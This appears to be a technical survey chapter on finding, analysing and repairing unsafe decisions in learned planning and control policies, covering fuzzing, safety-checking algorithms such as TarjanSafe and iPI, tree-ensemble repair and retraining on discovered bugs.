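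A model can reduce this risk by including more outcomes than are likely to happen. Jain and colleagues could not represent the Turtlebot's sensors exactly, so their model allowed a range of readings after each move. If the range contains every reading that can really occur, a proof of safety in the model also holds for the robot. A failing run in the model may be impossible on the robot, because the model also allows readings that never occur.

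The specification can be wrong too. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never enter a conference room while the room is busy. Their formula can be read as "always busy, implies not in the room". Under the usual rules for such formulas, this constrains only the robot's starting position, and only if the room is busy forever. The intended rule needs brackets, as in "always (busy implies not in the room)". A tool could prove the version without brackets even for a robot that regularly enters the room while it is busy.

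Whether a policy passes also depends on the details of the definition. Jain and colleagues, like Schubert and Höller, count a failure only if it happens before the run reaches the goal. If the truck's goal were to reach the last cell, a truck that arrived there too fast to stop would pass. In Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 version, a run ends if the policy picks an inapplicable action, so a policy that gets stuck this way can also pass.

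A proof covers only the stated start states. In the corridor, adding cell 7 to the start states would make the policy unsafe. The user would have to run the program again for any start state outside the original set.

A proof, like a test, has to cover the whole decision procedure the system will use, including any restriction to applicable actions. Rounding can change which action is chosen when two actions have almost equal scores. Any retraining requires a new proof.

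Supporters of proof can reply that testing in a simulator relies on most of these assumptions too. If the simulated floor isn't slippery, a million test runs won't reveal the problem with cell 7. A tester also has to choose a failure condition and start states, and the results apply only to the version tested. Testing also adds the risk of missing a failure that the simulator allows.

This is a good reply, but proof and testing do not always use equally good models. A simulator can include friction, camera images and other details that current solvers cannot handle, and it can run the deployed program unchanged. Tests on the physical system avoid the simulator's errors but are slow and cover only a few situations.

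A tester can use such runs to check the model behind a proof. For each recorded step, a program checks whether the model allows the observed outcome. If the robot moves from cell 4 to cell 7 and the model doesn't allow that move, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies, even if that run ended safely.

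## Finding, repairing and rechecking unsafe decisions

A failing run shows that a policy is unsafe, but not which of its decisions to change. In FOND planning, programs can now find failing runs, locate the decisions responsible, change them and check the repaired policy.

The version of the earlier truck example where the brakes fail at most once per run shows how. At speed v, the truck may need v(v + 1)/2 free cells to stop if the brakes can still fail, and v(v − 1)/2 if they have already failed. Suppose the policy holds the truck's speed while more than five cells are free, then brakes at every step until the truck stops, and keeps it stopped.

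### Steering runs towards failure

The fuzzer of Jain and colleagues looks ahead through the possible outcomes of the policy's actions and follows the ones that bring the run closer to failure:

1. Choose a start state at random.
2. List every state that the policy's next action could lead to.
3. If one of them is a failure, return the run. If there are no further states to explore, give up on this attempt.
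4. Otherwise, estimate how far each state is from failure. If one is closer than all the others, continue from there.
5. If several tie for closest, look another step ahead, up to a depth limit.

The distance estimate measures how far the numbers in the state are from meeting the failure condition. For the truck, it depends on the number of free cells. Suppose a truck is moving at speed 1 with five free cells ahead, and its brakes may fail any number of times. It runs off the end only if braking fails six times in a row. A fuzzer that chooses between the two outcomes with equal probability finds this failure about once in 64 tries. The steered fuzzer finds it on the first try, because each braking failure leaves the truck closer to the end.

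The estimate can be misleading because it ignores speed, so a stopped truck with one free cell looks more dangerous than a fast one with three. A less strict version of the fuzzer therefore picks states at random, each with probability proportional to e⁻ʰ, where h is the state's estimated distance. If two states have distances 1 and 3, it picks the closer one about 88% of the time.

Jain and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times per policy. In the domains where actions have several outcomes, steering found many more failing runs than uniform sampling did, except in Blocksworld, where no version found any. Looking ahead without a depth limit found the most failures but took by far the longest. Every version had the same number of attempts, so the comparison did not account for differences in running time.

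### Deciding whether a state is safe

To tell whether a failure was avoidable, the tester needs to know whether any policy is safe from a given state. Jain and colleagues' most effective algorithm for this, TarjanSafe, is a depth-first search. It treats failure states as unsafe and goal states as safe. In any other state, it tries the applicable actions in turn, and the state is safe if at least one action has only safe possible outcomes. Otherwise, the state is unsafe.

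At (6, 3), the truck has six free cells, speed 3 and the brake failure still to come. Accelerating leads to (2, 4) and holding speed leads to (3, 3), which are both unsafe while the failure is still to come. Braking leads to (4, 2) if the brakes work, and the truck then needs at most three cells to stop. If the brakes fail, it leads to (3, 3) with no more failures to come, and the truck needs exactly three cells to stop. Both outcomes of braking are safe, so (6, 3) is safe.

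A run that circles forever without failing is also safe, so the search can accept an action that leads back to a state it is still examining. But it must not record the result too early. Suppose a robot in a lobby has to move to either a landing or a balcony. The only move from the balcony leads to the landing, where the only move leads either to the balcony or down a stairwell, which is a failure.

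The search tries the landing first and goes on to the balcony. The balcony's only move leads back to the landing, which is still under examination, so the balcony looks safe for now. The search then finds the stairwell and marks the landing as unsafe. If it had already recorded the balcony as safe, it would send the robot there and wrongly conclude that the lobby is safe.

TarjanSafe avoids this by using Tarjan's algorithm to find strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. It records a state as safe only if that state is the first one the search reached in its group and the search has finished checking everything the result depends on. It can record a state as unsafe immediately.

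### Working backwards to the fault

Suppose the fuzzer returns a run in which the truck starts at (9, 3), holds its speed twice, and then brakes without success at (3, 3). Its next attempt works, but it still moves two cells and runs off the end. Fault analysis checks the states in reverse order:

| State | Brake failure still to come? | Free cells needed | Safe? | Policy's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
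| (0, 3) | No | 3 | No | Brake |
| (3, 3) | Yes | 6 | No | Brake |
| (6, 3) | Yes | 6 | Yes | Hold |
| (9, 3) | Yes | 6 | Yes | Hold |

The fault is the decision to hold at (6, 3), since it leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Holding at (9, 3) is not a fault, because it leads to (6, 3), which is still safe. Working backwards saves time because the search from (6, 3) reaches (3, 3), which is already known to be unsafe.

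The analysis continues to the start of the run because a run can contain more than one fault. For example, if the brakes always work after (3, 3), the truck stops just before the end and is safe again. A different policy might then start driving again and commit another fault.

TarjanSafe found a fault in 86% of Jain and colleagues' test cases, and almost always only one. The other 14% may include runs that were already unsafe at the start, which need not contain a fault, and runs too hard to analyse within the limits. TarjanSafe analysed most individual states in less than a second. Proving that no policy is safe from a state was harder than finding a safe policy, and on the most difficult of these cases a general planning algorithm called LRTDP did slightly better than TarjanSafe.

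### Safety with a limited number of departures

Some failures can be avoided by changing only a few of the policy's decisions. Jain and colleagues call a state r-safe if some policy is safe when started there and departs from the tested policy at most r times in any run. The state (6, 3) is 1-safe because the truck has to brake there instead of holding, but can then safely follow the tested policy whether or not the brakes fail.

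The number of departures needed in the worst case, J(s), satisfies

J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′)],

where c(s, a) is 0 if a is the tested policy's choice and 1 if it is not. J is 0 in goal states and r + 1 in failure states, so a failure always exceeds the allowance. The state is r-safe exactly when J(s) is at most r.

Cycles cause problems here too. If the policy selects an action that leaves a stopped truck where it is, the equation for that action reduces to J(s) = J(s), which is true for any value of J(s). The calculation therefore has to start with J at 0 everywhere outside the failure states and raise it only where the equation requires.

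A safe state may not be r-safe for any finite r. Suppose the brakes can fail any number of times and the tested policy starts driving whenever the truck is stationary. The truck is safe only if it never moves, so a safe policy has to deviate from the tested one at every step, forever.

In the experiments, 1-safety was often harder to prove than ordinary safety. TarjanSafe could usually prove ordinary safety by finding a cycle that avoids failure, but repeating a cycle that contains a departure from the policy uses up any finite allowance of departures. Disproving 1-safety was usually much quicker than disproving safety, because the search has fewer alternatives to rule out. But a state that is not 1-safe may still be safe, so the limited version is best for finding how small a correction would be enough.

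### A worst case for TarjanSafe

In 2026, Schmalz and Jain proved that TarjanSafe can take exponential time. Their example has layers of two states each, with a single state at either end. Every action can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last state leads back to the first. No state is unsafe, but TarjanSafe cannot record any state as safe until it has finished searching from the first one. It therefore searches the later layers again for every path that reaches them. With 30 layers, the example has 62 states but more than a billion paths.

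A simple alternative starts from the failure states and works out which other states are unsafe. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of transitions. But the benchmarks have far too many failure states to list, and the program ran out of memory.

Schmalz and Jain's new algorithm, iPI, keeps a permanent record of the states it has proved unsafe and makes repeated passes:

1. Start from the state in question and build a policy, choosing in each state the first action that does not lead to a known unsafe state.
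2. Visit each state only once per pass, and provisionally accept any state already seen.
3. If every action in a state leads to an unsafe state, record that state as unsafe.
4. Stop if the pass meets no unsafe states, which proves the start safe, or if the start itself turns out to be unsafe. Otherwise, begin another pass.

The robot in the lobby shows why one pass may not be enough. The first pass provisionally accepts the balcony, marks the landing as unsafe and then selects the balcony as the alternative. But the balcony's only move leads to a state now marked unsafe, so the second pass marks the balcony and then the lobby as unsafe too.

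Each unsuccessful pass proves at least one more state unsafe, so with n states there are at most n passes. If there are m actions in total and each has at most b outcomes, the running time is at most proportional to b × m × n.

iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast on scaled-up versions of the 2025 benchmarks, and iPI decided almost all states within a second. Schmalz and Jain also built a task in which a bird circles an obstacle course indefinitely. The time needed to prove states safe in this task grew exponentially faster for TarjanSafe than for iPI. The two algorithms performed similarly on the task's unsafe states, because they can prove a state unsafe without trying every path. iPI is therefore the better default, although the two will perform similarly on many problems.

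Surprisingly, trying the learned policy's own choice first did not help iPI. Trying actions in the order the model lists them worked just as well and required no sorting.

### Changing a decision in a tree ensemble

Once the analysis has located the faults, the policy has to choose differently in those states. Cascioli and colleagues repair tree ensembles by changing the scores stored in their leaves. Suppose the truck's policy has two trees, and the leaves for (6, 3) contain these scores:

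| | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tree 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The policy holds because 0.9 is the highest total. The repair looks for new leaf scores that minimize the sum of all the absolute changes, subject to one condition for each fault (s, a):

new score of a in s < highest new score of any other applicable action in s.

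Here, lowering the score for holding by slightly more than 0.2 is enough to make the policy brake. Making it accelerate would take a change of more than 0.7, so the repair does not do that.

The condition only requires the decision to change, so the new decision may also be unsafe. If accelerating had a total of 0.8, the smallest change would make the truck accelerate, which is also a fault. The next round of testing can find this fault. The program keeps all earlier faults on its list, so holding and accelerating would then both be ruled out, leaving only braking.

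A leaf usually covers many states, so one change can correct several faults. Holding is also a fault at (7, 3) and (8, 3). If those states share their leaves with (6, 3), the same repair may fix all three. But if the leaves also cover states with much more room, the truck may brake there unnecessarily and stop before it reaches its goal.

Sometimes no set of leaf scores will work. Suppose two faulty states have the same two applicable actions and lead to the same leaf in every tree. The ensemble gives the actions the same scores in both states, so changing the scores cannot repair both if one state needs the first action and the other needs the second. The program then adds a small tree that separates the two states, with all its scores initially set to zero, and tries again. Cascioli and colleagues proved that this process always ends with a repair for every fault on the list.

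Neural networks are harder to repair this way than tree ensembles because any weight may affect the decision in a given state. Repairing a tree ensemble only requires changing the leaves that the faulty states reach.

### The debugging loop

Cascioli and colleagues combine these steps in a loop:

1. Fuzz the policy to find failing runs.
2. Analyse those runs to find faults.
3. Add any new faults to the list, repair the policy and return to step 1.
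4. If there are no new faults, try to prove the policy safe.
5. If the proof attempt finds a failing run, analyse that run and continue. If it proves safety, stop.

With unlimited time and memory, the loop always ends with a safe policy under these assumptions:

- The state space is finite.
- Some policy is safe from every possible start state.
- The fuzzer has a nonzero chance of generating any run of the policy.
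- Fault analysis finds every fault on a run.
- The repair method can fix any list of faults.
- The verifier always reaches a correct answer.

If every start state is safe, each failing run must contain a fault, so there is always something to repair. The loop keeps a record of every repaired fault, and a finite problem has only finitely many faults.

Without the second assumption, the verifier could keep finding a failing run with no fault to repair. In practice, Cascioli and colleagues stop the loop when this happens. Fuzzing, analysis and repair will still eventually fix every fault, but the resulting policy cannot be safe from every start. This guarantee does not extend to continuous state spaces.

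### What the loop achieved

Cascioli and colleagues tested the loop on ensembles of 20 trees. They repaired each policy using 10,000 start states and evaluated it on 10,000 others. The Blocksworld and Beluga problems have fewer start states, so they used all of them for both repair and evaluation. A start state counted as unsafe if at least one possible run from it failed. To check this, they explored every state the policy could reach from that start, or sampled 100 runs if there were too many states to explore.

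The table gives results for eight of the policies.

| Policy | Unsafe start states | Runs that reached the goal | Faults on the list | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1.1% → 0.0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | 1 | Yes |
| Blocksworld, with costs | 1.3% → 0.0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | 15 | No |
| Beluga, five jigs | 100% → 0.0% | 69.4% → 100% | 2,574 | Yes |
| One-way road | 100% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 98.8% | 11,349 | No |
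| Icy one-way road with parking | 99.9% → 21.1% | 46.2% → 46.2% | 2,431 | No |
| Icy two-way road | 100% → 0.0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | 989 | Yes |
| Transport | 2.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 26 | No |
| Car following another car | 22.4% → 0.0% | 77.6% → 100% | 2,224 | No |

Verification proved the safety of six of the 21 policies in the paper's main results and nine of the 47 in its full results. Many of the other attempts hit the 12-hour limit, and those for the continuous control tasks ran out of memory.

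Dropping verification from the loop usually made no difference to the measured share of unsafe start states. The only exception in the main results was the icy two-way road, where 29.3% of start states were still unsafe without verification and none were with it. The full results include two more versions of that road, where the share fell from 45.9% to none and from 2.7% to 0.1% when verification was included. Fuzzing had missed failing runs that the verifier found. Attempting a proof can therefore be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed, because the attempt can also find failures.

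Without verification, the loop took about an hour or less for most of the policies. Cascioli and colleagues say it never took longer, but their tables contain exceptions. The repair solver alone took 45 hours for Beluga with five jigs, and fault analysis took 13 hours for the largest icy two-way road. For two larger Beluga problems, the solver ran out of time and produced no repaired policy.

### What safety cost

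Repair often helped policies reach the goal, since a run that fails cannot reach it. The clearest exceptions are the two Blocksworld policies. The goal-reaching rate of the one with costs fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy started cycling, which neither fault analysis nor verification would flag.

In the other Blocksworld policy, repairing a single fault lowered the goal-reaching rate by 14 percentage points. Cascioli and colleagues also tried a narrower repair, adding a "penalty tree" that only lowers the score of the faulty action in that exact state. In this policy, the penalty tree also reduced the measured share of unsafe start states to 0.0%, and the goal-reaching rate was 92.8%. When a policy has only a few faults, a tester should try the narrower repair too and keep whichever repaired policy does better.

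The Transport policy's unsafe share fell to 0.0%, but the policy never reached its goal of delivering packages, before or after repair.

### Zero unsafe start states without a proof

A result of 0.0% is encouraging for a policy without a proof, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the tester got it. At best, all of 10,000 randomly chosen start states were safe, and the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the share of unsafe start states. But the published figures are rounded to one decimal place, so as many as four of the 10,000 could have been unsafe, which would raise the upper limit to about 0.09%.

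The limit is even weaker if the tester only sampled runs from each start. Suppose each unsafe start leads to failure in one run out of 1,000. A hundred runs from such a start have only a 9.5% chance of exposing the failure, so the upper limit on the share of unsafe starts rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%. If failing runs could be rarer still, the test sets no useful limit.

However, the test gives an upper bound on the failure rate, as long as the simulator draws outcomes with realistic probabilities. Taking only the first run from each start gives 10,000 independent runs, and if none of them fails, the failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This may be enough for an operator who can accept rare failures, but showing that every possible run is safe still requires a proof.

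Cascioli and colleagues also drew their start states uniformly, which may not match any real use. In Blocksworld and Beluga, they tested every start state, so the choice of starts introduced no sampling error. If they had also explored every outcome from each start state, a count of zero would be a proof within the model.

### Retraining on discovered bugs

Neural policies have no leaves to adjust, so the usual remedy is more training. In 2025, Eniser and colleagues built testing into training. They created a fixed pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of easier and harder states and tested the policy on it after every 2% of training. They collected any bug states and started some later training runs from these instead of from an ordinary start state. If a state remained a bug, they added it to the collection again, which made later runs more likely to start from it.

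A run starts from a bug with probability α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average change in reward between consecutive runs, as a fraction of the highest reward. With α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, 40% of runs start from bugs. This share falls when rewards fluctuate more, so that the policy does not forget how to handle ordinary starts.

Eniser and colleagues compared training on bugs with standard training in six domains. Among policies with similar rewards, those trained on bugs had clearly fewer bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly fewer in two other domains. Results were mixed in the remaining two, including BipedalWalker. Training on bugs produced high-reward policies slightly less often than standard training did.

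They warn that the method can overfit when a domain has few bugs. Their evaluation would not fully reveal this, because it counted bugs in the same pool that supplied the starting states for training. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to states the policy had trained on.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for repairing a policy with examples of what to do instead. The examples come from successful runs that a fuzzer found without the policy's help. When the policy fails a test, the method selects the parts of those runs that pass close to the point of failure. It then retrains the policy on a mixture of these examples and the policy's own experience, gradually raising the share of examples from zero to half. The gradual increase is meant to correct the policy without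 disrupting the rest of its behaviour.

In an experiment with agents that play Super Mario Bros., the first round of repair brought the share of failed tests in level 3 close to zero. The agent's reward stayed low because it was now failing at a point that none of the tests covered. Adding examples from near that point in a second round fixed this, and the reward rose.

In level 4, the first round mostly corrected the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and the agent became less safe overall. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of the five repetitions. Simply training the original agents for another 15,000 episodes made them no safer in level 3 and sometimes less safe in level 4, so the examples helped more than the extra training did.

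Tree repair needs a formal model for its fault analysis and proofs, but by changing leaf scores it guarantees a changed decision for every fault on the list. Retraining needs no formal model and can work with images, but it does not guarantee that any particular decision will change. Both methods can spoil decisions that used to be good.

### Retesting with fresh cases

A repaired policy should pass the tests that exposed its faults, but passing them is weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. In the task where one car follows another, the penalty trees changed all 2,224 listed faulty decisions, so the policy would have passed a retest of those decisions. However, the share of new start states that were unsafe remained at 22.4%. On the one-way road, penalty trees for 11,349 faults reduced that share only from 100% to 95.3%.

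Changing the leaf scores for the same faults reduced these shares to 0.0% and 1.2%. Both repairs would have scored perfectly in a retest on the old faults, and only testing from new start states showed that one was far better than the other.

Fresh cases are also necessary because a repaired policy takes different paths. It may never visit the states where the original policy failed, or it may have acquired weaknesses elsewhere, as the agent in level 4 did. The tester should therefore replay the old failures and also run the fuzzer again on the repaired policy.

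Start states used to guide a repair are as unsuitable for estimating the failure rate as those used in training. A tester who expects several rounds of repair can use one random sample of start states to guide the repairs and keep another to test the version that might be deployed.
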